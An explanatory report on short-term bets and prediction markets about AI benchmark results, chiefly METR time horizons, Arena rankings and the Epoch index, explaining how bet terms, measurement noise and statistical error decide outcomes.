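# Short-term bets on AI benchmark scores: telling trend from noise

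## What people bet on, and what trend and noise mean here

A short-term bet on AI progress is a wager or scored forecast about how well AI systems will do on a published test by a date a few weeks to about two years away. People bet for money, play money or reputation, and often treat the outcomes as evidence of how fast AI is improving.

One such bet is on a measurement by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a system's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the system would complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled human needs for the task. Manifold, a website where people trade predictions for play money, has a market called *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* on the longest horizon METR will have measured for any system by the end of 2026. Traders can bet "yes" or "no" on eighteen thresholds from 6 to 50 hours. If the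 longest horizon is 21.5 hours, "yes" bets win on thresholds of 21 hours or less, and "no" bets win on thresholds of 22 hours or more. At one point, prices implied a 71% chance of a figure above 16 hours, 53% above 20, 34% above 24 and 5% above 50, which puts the median a little over 20 hours.

### The numbers people bet on

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a scoring rule, that people use to compare AI systems. In Filan's interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, says that systems usually do very poorly on a new benchmark, then improve over time until they reach 100%, or a lower ceiling set by errors in the test. The benchmark is then saturated, meaning that it is too easy to distinguish the best systems from one another.

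Many bets are on the record score, the best score any system has reached by a given date. A record can never fall, because a weaker new system doesn't change it. The Manifold bet is one of these, because only the longest horizon counts.

A score also depends on the software around the model and the amount of computing it is allowed. To attempt a task that takes hours, a language model needs software that passes it the instructions, lets it run programs and feeds back the results. This report calls the software and the computing allowance together the harness. METR calls the software a "scaffold". According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff choose a scaffold for each model after trials on a small set of practice tasks, so the published number describes a model in a particular harness.

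Most of the bets are on four kinds of number. The simplest is the percentage of tasks a system solves when testers run it on every task.

METR calculates the time horizon by fitting a curve to a system's successes and failures on tasks that take people different amounts of time. In Rein's examples, a person takes seconds to pick out which of several files is likely to hold a password, and an experienced data scientist takes a few minutes to write a short script to process a table of data. An engineer takes about eight hours to repair a neural network whose internal word representations someone has scrambled. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are. People often mistake a two-hour horizon for the time a system can work unattended, but systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

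The research organisation Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by collecting the results of many systems on many benchmarks and fitting one statistical model to them all. The model estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and a single score for each system. The website Arena, formerly LMArena, bases its ratings on users' votes. It shows a user two answers to the same request from unnamed systems, asks which is better, and computes ratings from many such votes. On its chess-style scale, a system that leads another by 100 points wins about 64% of the votes between them.

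### Odds, and three ways to bet

Odds can be converted to a probability. Suppose someone stakes 1 to win 5 on an event with probability *p*. The average gain is 5*p* and the average loss is 1 − *p*. These are equal when *p* = 1/6, so the bet is worth taking only if the bettor thinks the event is more likely than that. In general, staking *a* to win *b* breaks even when the probability is *a*/(*a* + *b*).

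*Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* sets out a wager at these same odds. Remmelt stakes $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against $25,000 from Marcus, and the post gives the implied probability as 16.67%. The bet is about company revenue rather than a benchmark, but the arithmetic is the same. Remmelt should think the chance of a crash is higher than one in six, and Marcus should think it is lower. An outsider learns only that the implied probability lies somewhere between their two beliefs.

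In a private wager like this one, two people write their own terms and rely on each other to pay. Remmelt and Marcus defined a crash as at least two of three events, including annual revenue below $1.6 billion at OpenAI and below $400 million at Anthropic. Early in 2026, Marcus reported in the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* that he had asked Remmelt to pay because both companies' revenues had already exceeded those amounts.

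In a prediction market, traders bet against a crowd instead of a single opponent. A trader who buys "yes" at 71% pays 71 for a claim worth 100 if the event happens, so they risk 71 to win 29. Anyone can join or sell out before the market closes, so the price moves as news arrives. In Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by February 2026, per METR?*, one trader called 6 to 8 hours the obvious bet on current trends. That bracket later traded at 0.1%, and 8 to 16 hours traded at 92%. Markets can also form around private bets. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered even odds that at most one event on a list would happen by 1 January 2026. The list included scores above 80% on every part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, and above 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Other people could trade on who would win in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer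 AI timelines*.

A scored survey involves no stakes, and it collects a number from each person, whereas a wager shows only which side of a threshold someone bet on. *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, from the AI Futures Project, announced a survey that the forecasting group ran with AI Digest, after a first round for 2025. Participants forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and public opinion, and the organisers combine the answers by taking the median of everyone's median forecast. At the end of the year they score each person and publish a leaderboard, which had 413 places for 2025. The organiser who judged the outcomes left himself off it.

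A commenter on the Manifold market for the end of 2026 informally polled METR's staff. Assuming METR would still be reporting a comparable figure, twelve of them gave an average probability of 68% to a horizon above 16 hours, close to the traders' 71%. They put the chance that the market would resolve clearly at about 60%.

### Trend, noise, scatter and systematic error

A trend is the steady rate of change underlying a series of scores. For a percentage score, it might be two points a month. For the time horizon, METR expresses it as a doubling time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which introduced the metric in March 2025, found a doubling time of about seven months over the previous six years. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a larger set of tasks for the newer models, found about the same doubling time, 196 days.

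Any bet on a future horizon is therefore also a bet on a doubling time. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the longest horizon, at 2 hours 17 minutes. Reaching 8 hours a year later would take 3.5-fold growth, which is 1.8 doublings, or one every 6.6 months. Reaching 12 hours would take 2.4 doublings, or one every five months. Manifold's *Best AI time horizon by August 2026, per METR?* listed doubling times like these beside its brackets, with 6.6 months rounded to seven.

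Scores seldom sit exactly on the trend. Imagine a benchmark on which a new system appears every two months and the true level, meaning the average a system would get over endless repeated runs, rises by two points each time:

| | Jan | Mar | May | Jul | Sep | Nov |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True level (%) | 50 | 52 | 54 | 56 | 58 | 60 |
| Measured score (%) | 51 | 51 | 55 | 53 | 59 | 60 |

The measured score fell from 55% to 53% between May and July, although the true level rose as usual. Anyone who bet in May that July's system would beat 55% lost. From July to September the measured score rose six points, so looking at those two months alone would suggest three times the true pace.

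The differences between the two rows are measurement noise, which is random variation that would come out differently if the testers ran the test again. Language models' scores are noisy because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail on the next. METR found that, among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest. METR runs each task six times to average out some of this noise. Noise can also look like real improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR asked six models to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 seemed to make gains, but these disappeared when METR checked them carefully.

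Scatter is a wider term, meaning the spread of systems around the trend line from any cause. Suppose July's system really was weaker because its developer had built a cheap model rather than a strong one. Retesting would then keep giving 53%, and the point would stay below the line.

Systematic error pushes results in one direction, and averaging more runs does not shrink it. If the answer key marks some correct answers wrong, every score in the table might be five points too low, however often the test is repeated. This kind of error can make the level wrong while leaving the trend intact. For example, METR treats its estimates of how long each task takes a human as exact. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines the effect of errors in those estimates. An error as large as the spread between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons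 by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. With an error that large, a published horizon of 20 hours could represent a true horizon anywhere from about 9 to 46 hours, a range that covers most of the thresholds in the Manifold market.

### Who wins, and what the result shows

None of that would matter to a trader in the market, which pays out on the figure METR reports, even if that figure contains errors. A bet can therefore have a clear winner even when it is unclear what the result shows about AI progress.

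The published number and the bet's terms determine who wins, so the way METR calculates its estimates can decide the result. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) discusses a possible correction that might lower the leading models' time horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would lower a 20-hour estimate to 14 hours and reverse the result of a bet with a 16-hour threshold, without any change in what the systems can do.

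What a result shows depends on whether people with rival views expected different results, and on whether the measurement can tell those results apart. In August 2025, one person might have expected the record to double every seven months and another every five. By the arithmetic above, they would expect about 8 hours and 12 hours a year later, so they might bet on whether the record would be above or below 10 hours. One of them would win, but the measurement may not be able to tell their forecasts apart. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR's estimate was 12 hours, and both forecasts fall well within its confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, pointed out that this estimate was double the previous leader's from two months before, and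 that nobody could say whether the acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

People also disagree about the shape of the trend. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four growth curves to METR's data and finds that they describe the past equally well but diverge in the future. A reply to the post objects that the alternatives seem to fit badly when the data go back to 2019. That is a fair point about the long run, but it offers little help in choosing a curve for next year. Doublings also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

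Benchmarks also differ from the work they stand for. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that systems handle far shorter tasks in real research than METR's chart suggests, and that the gap is widening. METR has been adding less tidy work to its tests. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026, six weeks before the Manifold bet ends. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but METR's employees judged none of the new evaluations that models designed to be useful. A trader could win a bet on a high threshold even if models still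 had these limitations.

### Why people bet short

The main attraction of short-term bets is quick feedback, which someone forecasting the world of 2050 doesn't get. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explained how she had forecast METR's longest time horizon for the end of that year. The record was about five hours and had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which pointed to somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to 24 in case the pace had picked up. Within weeks, METR had tested Opus 4.6, which solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time, and Cotra no longer found her forecast plausible.

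Short bets also hold people to account while others still remember what they said. The AI Futures Project gives this as a reason for its surveys, saying its staff found it useful to register forecasts in advance and compare them with what happened. In a seven-year bet, a locked-up stake earns nothing, and if no third party holds the money, the winner has to find the loser and persuade him to pay.

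The drawback is that the trend changes scores little in a short time, while the noise in a score is as large after two months as after ten. Suppose each score in the table has a typical random error of two points. The typical error in the difference between two scores is then 2.8 points. For systems two months apart, the true gap is only two points, so the newer one will score lower about 24% of the time. At ten months the gap is ten points, and that chance falls to about 1 in 5,000.

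## The terms that decide what a bet is about

Loose wording, like noise, can cause the wrong side to win a bet. Two people can accept every score METR publishes and still disagree about who won. To prevent this, they need to agree in advance on the metric, the set of tasks, the success level, which systems count, the starting value, the date, the source, and what happens if there is a tie or the source changes.

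### Terms that look like formalities

Most of these terms seem trivial until the outcome of a bet depends on one of them, such as the success level. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, the longest METR had recorded, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. Anyone betting on "a big jump in METR's time horizon" would need to know which figure the other side meant.

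Dates cause trouble because METR measures models after their release, and on no fixed timetable. If a developer releases a model in mid-December 2026 and METR publishes its horizon in January, the figure would probably come too late for the Manifold market on the longest horizon METR has measured by the end of 2026. The AI researcher Samuel Albanie chose a different rule for Manifold's *Will METR's "50%-task-completion time horizon" SotA double in under 7 months?* ("SotA", or state of the art, means the record). He counted a model from the day the public could use it, and kept the market open for 30 more days so that METR could test models released near the deadline. In the AI 2026 survey from the AI Futures Project, the forecaster Eli Lifland resolves the questions and can decide whether to include a late measurement.

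The survey also has detailed rules on which systems count. The full terms are in Manifold's copy of the survey's question on METR's doubling time, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* A system may use tools and any scaffold, but it may not make many attempts and let an automatic grader pick the best one, because human engineers don't have such a grader. It also may not cost more to run than people would cost for the same result. For example, a benchmark might have ten tasks that would cost $100, $200 and so on up to $1,000 in wages, and a system might solve six of them. The six cheapest tasks cost $2,100 together. For each of the four unsolved tasks, the rule adds the highest cost among those six, $600, for another $2,400. The system counts only if its whole run cost $4,500 or less.

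A baseline can go out of date while forecasts are still coming in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that asked for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 and gave a baseline of 1.5 hours, as of 20 April. METR published a new record on 8 May, before the survey closed, so late respondents could start from a higher number than early ones.

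The choice of sources can also make one outcome of a bet more likely. Traders in Manifold's *Sudden jump in AI long-horizon capabilities (1-4 hr version)* bet on whether AI would go from 50% success on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes to 50% success on tasks of one to four hours in less than a year. The market's creator would accept results on any dataset from OpenAI, METR or other large AI organisations, and from anyone else if the creator was more than 90% confident that the results were accurate. One favourable report from any of these many sources was enough for a "yes", and the market resolved "yes".

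### Four forms of bet

People word these bets in four main ways. One is to bet that a score will reach a threshold by a given date. Only one system has to reach it, so the outcome depends on the best result anyone gets in that period, including a lucky one. The bet can be settled before the deadline only if the answer is "yes".

A bet can also be on the value on a given date, with bettors naming a number or picking a bracket. This separates forecasts that were nearly right from those that were far off, which a single threshold can't do. For a record score, a long enough list of thresholds gives the same information. In the Manifold market on 2026, prices implied a 71% chance of a horizon above 16 hours and a 53% chance of one above 20, so traders gave an 18% chance to a record between 16 and 20 hours. This subtraction works only because a record never falls. A model's Arena rating can rise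 above 1,500 in May and drop below it in June, so "reaches 1,500 by 30 June" and "is above 1,500 on 30 June" are different bets.

Betting on a rate of growth, such as a doubling time, comes closest to betting on the trend itself, but it also needs the most terms. The two sides must agree on a start, an end and a way of drawing a line between them, and errors at both ends affect the result.

The last form is a bet on rank, such as which company will have the top model on a given day. It depends only on who is ahead, so the result might be the same even if every company's models improved twice as fast.

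### One market and its rival readings

In 2025 a Manifold user called plex opened the market *Will the METR long-horizons have a >6 month doubling time* without saying how to calculate the doubling time. Traders bet on whether it would exceed six months for at least a four-month period before 2026. The doubling time had been about seven months from 2019 to 2024 and about four months since then, and people disagreed about whether the faster pace would last.

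Five systems matter for the dispute. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives METR's figures for o3, Grok 4 and GPT-5. The figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is approximate and is inferred from one trader's remark that Grok 4 had doubled it.

| System | Release in 2025 | 50% time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February | about 55 |
| o3 | 16 April | 92 |
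| Grok 4 | 9 July | 110 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August | 137 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November | 289 |

A trader called Usaar33 measured that the horizon grew by a factor of 1.49 in the 113 days from o3 to GPT-5, a doubling time of 6.5 months. That interval is nine days short of four months, but no stronger system came out in those nine days, so measuring over the full four months would only lower the growth rate. On this reading the market should have resolved "yes" in August, and Usaar33 expected it to.

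Usaar33 later argued for a four-month lookback, treating a six-month doubling time as growth of about 12% a month, or a factor of 1.59 over any four months. From 9 July to 9 November, the record rose from 110 minutes to 137, a factor of 1.25, which is a doubling time of about 13 months. The answer is again "yes". Usaar33 exaggerated in saying that GPT-5 showed "far less" than 12% monthly growth over o3, since the figure was about 11.3%.

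Another trader, Mactuary, looked back six months instead. On this reading, a four-month clock restarts whenever a new model doubles a record set within the previous six months. GPT-5 more than doubled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's record, which was less than six months old, so the clock restarted on 7 August. Another model then had to double Grok 4's 110 minutes by 7 December. Opus 4.5 did so on 24 November with 289 minutes. Too little of the year remained for another four-month gap, so the answer is "no".

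On 30 November, plex settled on a six-month lookback at the 50% level and apologised for not specifying the mathematics more precisely. The market resolves "yes" if, for four months in a row, no new model doubles the record from six months before that model's release. Opus 4.5 is compared with o3, which held the record in late May, so its target was a horizon of 184 minutes. On Mactuary's version, the target was 220 minutes. Opus 4.5 passed both tests, but a model with a horizon of 200 minutes would have passed only plex's.

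| Reading | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from o3 to GPT-5 | 92 to 137 minutes in 113 days: doubling in 6.5 months | Yes |
| Four-month lookback | 110 to 137 minutes, July to November: doubling in about 13 months | Yes |
| Six-month lookback (plex's rule) | Opus 4.5 has 3.1 times the record of six months before | No |
| Growth from o3 to Opus 4.5 | 92 to 289 minutes in 222 days: doubling in 4.4 months | No |

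Plex's choice of the 50% level also mattered. At 80% success, o3 had a horizon of 20 minutes and Opus 4.5 had 27, far short of a doubling. With the same lookback, the bet would have resolved "yes" unless another model prevented it.

Both lookbacks also depend on when companies release models. If a single record-breaking model came out every five months, each with 2.4 times the horizon of the last, the doubling time would be a steady four months. But every gap between releases would contain a four-month stretch without improvement, so "yes" would win under either rule. Opus 4.5 actually arrived 13 days before the four months were up. If Anthropic had released it in mid-December and no other model had filled the gap, the answer under plex's rule would have been "yes" for almost the same rate of progress. This assumes that the months run from one release date to another. In calendar months,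 only September, October and November would have passed without a doubling, and the answer would still have been "no".

Manifold showed an 84% chance of "yes" on 2 November 2025, before the clarification, and 18% in early February 2026. Both the new wording and METR's figure for Opus 4.5, which came out between those dates, contributed to the fall. By February the deadline had passed more than a month earlier, but plex had not resolved the market. Under plex's rule, it should resolve "no".

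### Albanie's doubling market

Albanie's market left much less to argue about. He set a starting value of 40 minutes, a target of 80 minutes and a starting date of 24 February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. "Yes" would win if a publicly available model reached the target in less than 212 days, which he gave as 24 September. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, 51 days after the starting date, and it passed the target with 92 minutes.

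The 40 minutes was the height of METR's trend line on that date, not Claude's own score. Albanie adopted it after a trader objected that Claude was well above the line. Another trader pointed out that, with the trend-line figure, the market would have resolved "yes" on its first day without any new progress if Claude had been far enough above the line.

Claude's actual score posed a milder version of that problem. At about 55 minutes, it was already nearly half of the way through the doubling from 40 to 80. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the record would have risen from there to 80 minutes in just under four months. Someone who expected the old trend to continue, with the best model staying as far above the trend line as Claude was, should therefore have bet "yes". The terms made it easy to see who had won, but a win for "yes" was weak evidence that progress had sped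 up. If the bet had used Claude's score as the starting value, the target would have been about 110 minutes. Grok 4 would have been close to that target in July, and GPT-5 would have passed it in August, before the deadline.

Albanie's and plex's markets could both have resolved "yes", because the record more than doubled in the seven months after February and, on Usaar33's reading, also went through four months of slower growth.

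### Growth and level in the AI 2026 survey

The survey question on METR's doubling time uses only models that set a record when they came out, so it doesn't rely on two chosen systems. At each new record, the resolver takes all the record-setting models from the previous 12 months, plots the natural logarithm of their horizons against their release dates and fits a straight line by ordinary least squares. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by the slope.

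Every record in the window affects the slope, so two paths with the same start and finish can give different doubling times. Suppose the record rises from 5 hours to 20 in a year. With records of 8 and 12.6 hours after four and eight months, the fitted doubling time is 6 months, and the bracket of 6 to 6.5 months wins. If the record instead rises only to 5.5 hours in month nine and 6 hours in month ten, then jumps to 20 at the end, the fit gives 9.1 months, and the bracket above 7 wins. One trader on Manifold defended the method, arguing that METR's measurements are noisy, so the last point of the year might be a fluke.

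The window ends with the latest record, whether or not that record is recent. A trader worked out what would happen if METR published nothing after Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The resolver would use the seven record-setting models from the 12 months before that release, and the "2026" doubling time would be 3.7 months, based mostly on models released in 2025. The window can also hide a slowdown. If a model set a record in June and nothing beat it by December, the fitted doubling time would not change, even though progress on this measure had stopped for half a year.

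The survey's question on the Epoch Capabilities Index is a bet on a level. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* copies that question and has traders choose among brackets, mostly five points wide. The bracket containing the highest score Epoch AI reports as of 31 December wins. At one point the traders' median was about 172. The bet doesn't use a starting score, so an error in last year's score can't change the winner, and anyone who wants to calculate a growth rate from the outcome has to supply a starting score.

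### When the source changes its method

All three sets of terms have a fallback if the source changes. Albanie allowed for a successor organisation using a "demonstrably equivalent methodology". The survey's doubling-time question switches to a new METR suite if that suite is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" for tasks of the same length. For the index, the resolver uses Epoch's latest official scores. If their meaning has changed, Lifland may adjust them "as deemed appropriate to be comparable to the current scores" or declare the question ambiguous.

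Suppose METR replaced its tasks and every model's horizon came out 30% longer. The doubling time would not change, because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't affect the slope of their logarithms over time. But Albanie's target would still be 80 minutes, so a model with a horizon of 62 minutes on the old tasks would now pass. His terms allowed for a new organisation to take over the measurements, but not for a change in the measurement scale.

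Revisions rarely affect all models so evenly. In early 2026, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. If a correction lowered the record at the end of a year from 20 hours to 16 but left the record at the start at 5 hours, the doubling time between them would rise from 6 months to 7.2. The survey's fallback covers a new task suite, so it would not apply to METR's correction, which was a new calculation on the existing suite.

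METR's new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, is a better test of the survey's clause. It came out on 29 January 2026, four days after the survey closed, so people had based their forecasts on the old numbers. METR raised the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed or removed others that were confusing or easy to cheat on (METR, 2026). The organisation, its purpose and most of its method stayed the same, which makes "clear successor" easy to accept. "Comparable difficulty" is harder to check, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks and estimated the rest (METR, 2026). If the estimates are too long, a task labelled "ten hours" is easier than it looks, and these tasks determine the best models' horizons. A trader on Manifold noticed that the new suite also raised the figures for late 2025, so growth in 2026 would start from a higher point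 and the doubling time would look longer.

The suite in METR's November 2026 update fits the clause less well because its tasks are much more open-ended. They are also much longer, but that alone isn't a problem, since the clause compares tasks of equal length. Open-ended tasks require more judgement, and models were weaker at judgement than at coding, as Newsroom America reported. If an eight-hour task in the new suite requires more judgement than an eight-hour task in the old one, it is harder for models, and the two suites are not comparable in the sense the clause requires. The terms don't specify what to do in that case, except that Lifland makes the final decision.

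The index clause is more flexible but leaves more to Lifland's discretion. If Epoch subtracted ten points from every score, the top system would drop two brackets, and Lifland could add the points back. If Epoch instead added hard new benchmarks, and the refitted model spread the best systems further apart, no single correction would convert the new scores to the old scale. He would have to make a judgement call or declare the question ambiguous, and forecasters can't know in advance which he would choose.

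### The best model at noon

Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade with real money, runs monthly contracts on which company has the best AI model. They are bets on rank, and their terms leave the resolver little discretion. In *Which company has best AI model end of June?*, the winner is the company whose model is first on Arena's text leaderboard at noon, New York time, on 30 June 2026. If the site is down, the market stays open until the leaderboard returns, and the first check after that decides the winner. The contract drew 7,380 traders and about $5 million in volume. Traders in Plex's market, which has a more interesting question, had exchanged fewer than 900 units of play money.

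Arena publishes its ratings with and without "style control", a statistical adjustment meant to remove the effect of voters' tendency to prefer longer answers with more formatting. Polymarket has run contracts on both versions. The October 2025 contract, reproduced in Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of October?*, used ratings with style control off, and a December contract, in Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of December? (Style Control On)*, used ratings with it on. Google won both, but the two versions would produce different winners from the same votes if one company's model led only because its answers were long and neatly laid out.

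Ties are unlikely to matter often, but with millions of dollars at stake the contracts need a rule for them. In October and December, if two models had the same top score, the company whose name came first in the alphabet won. The terms didn't specify whether "the same" meant the rounded score on the page. If Google had 1,451.2 and OpenAI had 1,451.4, and the page displayed 1,451 for both, someone who bet on Google could have claimed a tie and therefore a win. The June 2026 terms order models by rank, then by score including any unrounded digits, and only then alphabetically, so OpenAI would win in this example if the two shared a rank.

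The extra digits decide who gets paid, but they are almost no evidence of which model is better. A one-point lead on Arena's scale means that voters prefer the leading model about 50.1% of the time, and the error in the ratings can easily be larger than one point. The contract pays the same for a one-point lead as for a 100-point lead.

The contract also doesn't measure progress. Google's wins in October and December could have happened whether every company was improving rapidly or none was improving at all, because a rank only compares models with each other. Its outcome depends on whose public model Arena's voters liked best at a particular moment, and so partly on release schedules. A company that puts a stronger model on the leaderboard at one o'clock on 30 June loses the June contract, even if that model stays in first place throughout July.

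## How uncertain a single score is

A system that scores 81% on a benchmark could easily have scored 79% or 83%. The benchmark's designers chose one set of tasks, and another set of the same kind might have suited the system better or worse. The system's results also vary from one attempt to the next. And because the developer trained the model from a random starting point, a second training run with the same data would have produced a slightly different model.

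These random errors differ in size, and some can't change the outcome of a bet. Faulty tasks and differences between harnesses cause systematic errors, which need separate treatment.

### The standard error of a percentage

Suppose a system would solve a share *p* of all tasks of a certain kind. Testers pick *n* of these tasks at random and run the system once on each, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. The average result is *p*. A success is 1 − *p* above this average and has probability *p*, while a failure is *p* below it and has probability 1 − *p*. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the average, is therefore *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). If the results are independent, the variance of the average of *n* results is *n* times smaller. The standard error is the square root of that:

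standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that testers use the measured score in place of *p* because *p* is unknown. A score falls within 1.96 standard errors of *p* about 95% of the time.

SWE-bench Verified asks systems to fix 500 real software problems and checks each fix with automated tests. For a score of 80.9%, *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.809 × 0.191, or 0.155. Dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.018, or 1.8 percentage points. The table also includes OSWorld, in which systems operate a desktop computer, and a set of 43 problems, which is about the size of the hardest mathematics tests.

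| Benchmark | Tasks | Score | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 80.9% | 1.8 points | ±3.4 points |
| OSWorld | 361 | 72.6% | 2.3 points | ±4.6 points |
| Small problem set | 43 | 50% | 7.6 points | ±15 points |

The formula applies to a single run. A score of exactly 80.9% on 500 tasks would mean 404.5 solved tasks, so it must be an average over several runs, and its error is somewhat below 1.8 points. The formula doesn't apply to a time horizon, which comes from a fitted curve.

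On a 500-task benchmark, the standard error of a score is largest at 50%, where it is 2.2 percentage points, and falls to 1.3 points at 90%. Halving the error requires four times as many tasks.

Tasks are not always independent. A reading test might have five questions about each passage, and a system that misunderstands the passage may get all five wrong. Bowyer and colleagues describe a correction for such tests, which Miller recommended in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). If 500 questions come in groups of five, and results within a group have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if the questions were independent. The score is then about as precise as one from 167 independent questions.

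### Small sets and nearly perfect scores

The 95% margin assumes that errors follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. Bowyer and colleagues argue that this assumption is unsafe for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated 80,000 sets of test results for imaginary systems whose true ability they knew, and checked how often the 95% range contained the true value. With 100 questions, it did so only 92.5% of the time.

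The standard error formula is least accurate for scores near 0% and 100%. If a system solves all 43 problems in a small set, its calculated standard error is zero, as if it could never fail a problem of that kind. If it solves 42, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 93% to an impossible 102%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval. The Wilson interval includes every value of *p* that would make the observed score unsurprising. It runs from 88% to 99.6% for a score of 42 out of 43 problems, and from 92% to 100% for all 43.

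The objection matters little in practice for larger sets. For a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks, the usual range is 77.5% to 84.3%, and the Wilson interval is 77.2% to 84.1%. Even with 43 problems, the two methods differ by less than a percentage point at each end when the score is 50%. The choice of method matters most when scores on a small benchmark are close to 100%, as in a bet on whether any system will exceed 95%.

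### Variation between tasks and between attempts

The formula combines two sources of error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) splits the total variance into data variance and prediction variance. Data variance arises because some tasks are harder for the system than others, so the score depends on which tasks are in the set. Prediction variance arises because the system gives different answers to the same task.

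For example, a system might always solve 300 of 500 tasks, never solve another 100, and solve each of the remaining 100 half the time. Its average score is 70%, so the total variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. Only the last 100 tasks can come out differently on a second run. Each has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and they make up a fifth of the set, so the prediction variance is 0.05. The other 0.16 is data variance.

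| Source | Variance | Standard error on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0.16 | 1.8 points |
| Variation between attempts | 0.05 | 1.0 point |
| Both | 0.21 | 2.0 points |

The variances add up, but the standard errors don't.

Two tests with the same average score can differ in how much of the variance comes from repeat runs and how much comes from differences between questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports on two sets of questions on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One set has word problems about simple tables, and the other has arguments to judge as logically valid or not. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another. A repeat run would therefore tend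 to change the score on the logic questions more.

Several teams have measured the variation between runs directly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models on SWE-bench Verified in two harnesses and at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words). Each of the twelve combinations was run ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. Depending on the combination, the best of the ten runs scored 2.2 to 6.0 points higher than the worst. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one of the harnesses, with single runs from 21.4% to 26.4%.

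The variation remained even with the temperature set to zero, which should make a model choose the most likely word every time. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they divide up the work, and this can change which word the model chooses. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two runs on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of the text. After that, each run continues from different text and may try a different solution.

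Results on individual tasks vary much more than total scores. *WatchPoint* (2026) describes tests of web-development skills in which a simulated user gives feedback only after a failed first attempt, so first attempts with and without this user should match. Even at temperature zero, one model's first attempts switched between pass and fail on 113 of 980 tasks between the two conditions. If each switch was equally likely to go either way, most would cancel out, leaving a typical net change of √113, or about 11 tasks, which is 1.1 percentage points. Switches cancel out less in a small set of tasks. Another model's score on one project, with about 20 tasks, went from 60% to 25%.

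Wang's data suggest a rule of thumb for estimating run-to-run error from a score alone. Most models solve many tasks almost every time and many others almost never, with fewer in between. Wang fits a curve to this pattern in which prediction variance is half the total, so the run-to-run error is about 70% of what the formula gives. For Qwen3-32B's score of 23.9%, the formula gives 1.9 points, and 70% of that is 1.3, compared with a measured 1.4. The rule is only approximate. For another model that averaged 31.4%, it predicts 1.5 points, but Bjarnason and colleagues measured 1.0.

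### Running the test again

Repeated runs average out the variation between attempts but leave the choice of tasks as it was. With *R* runs on each of *n* tasks, the variance of the average score is

(data variance + prediction variance/*R*)/*n*

For the example system that averages 70%, unlimited runs would reduce the error from 2.0 points to 1.8, about 13%. To reduce it further, testers would need more tasks.

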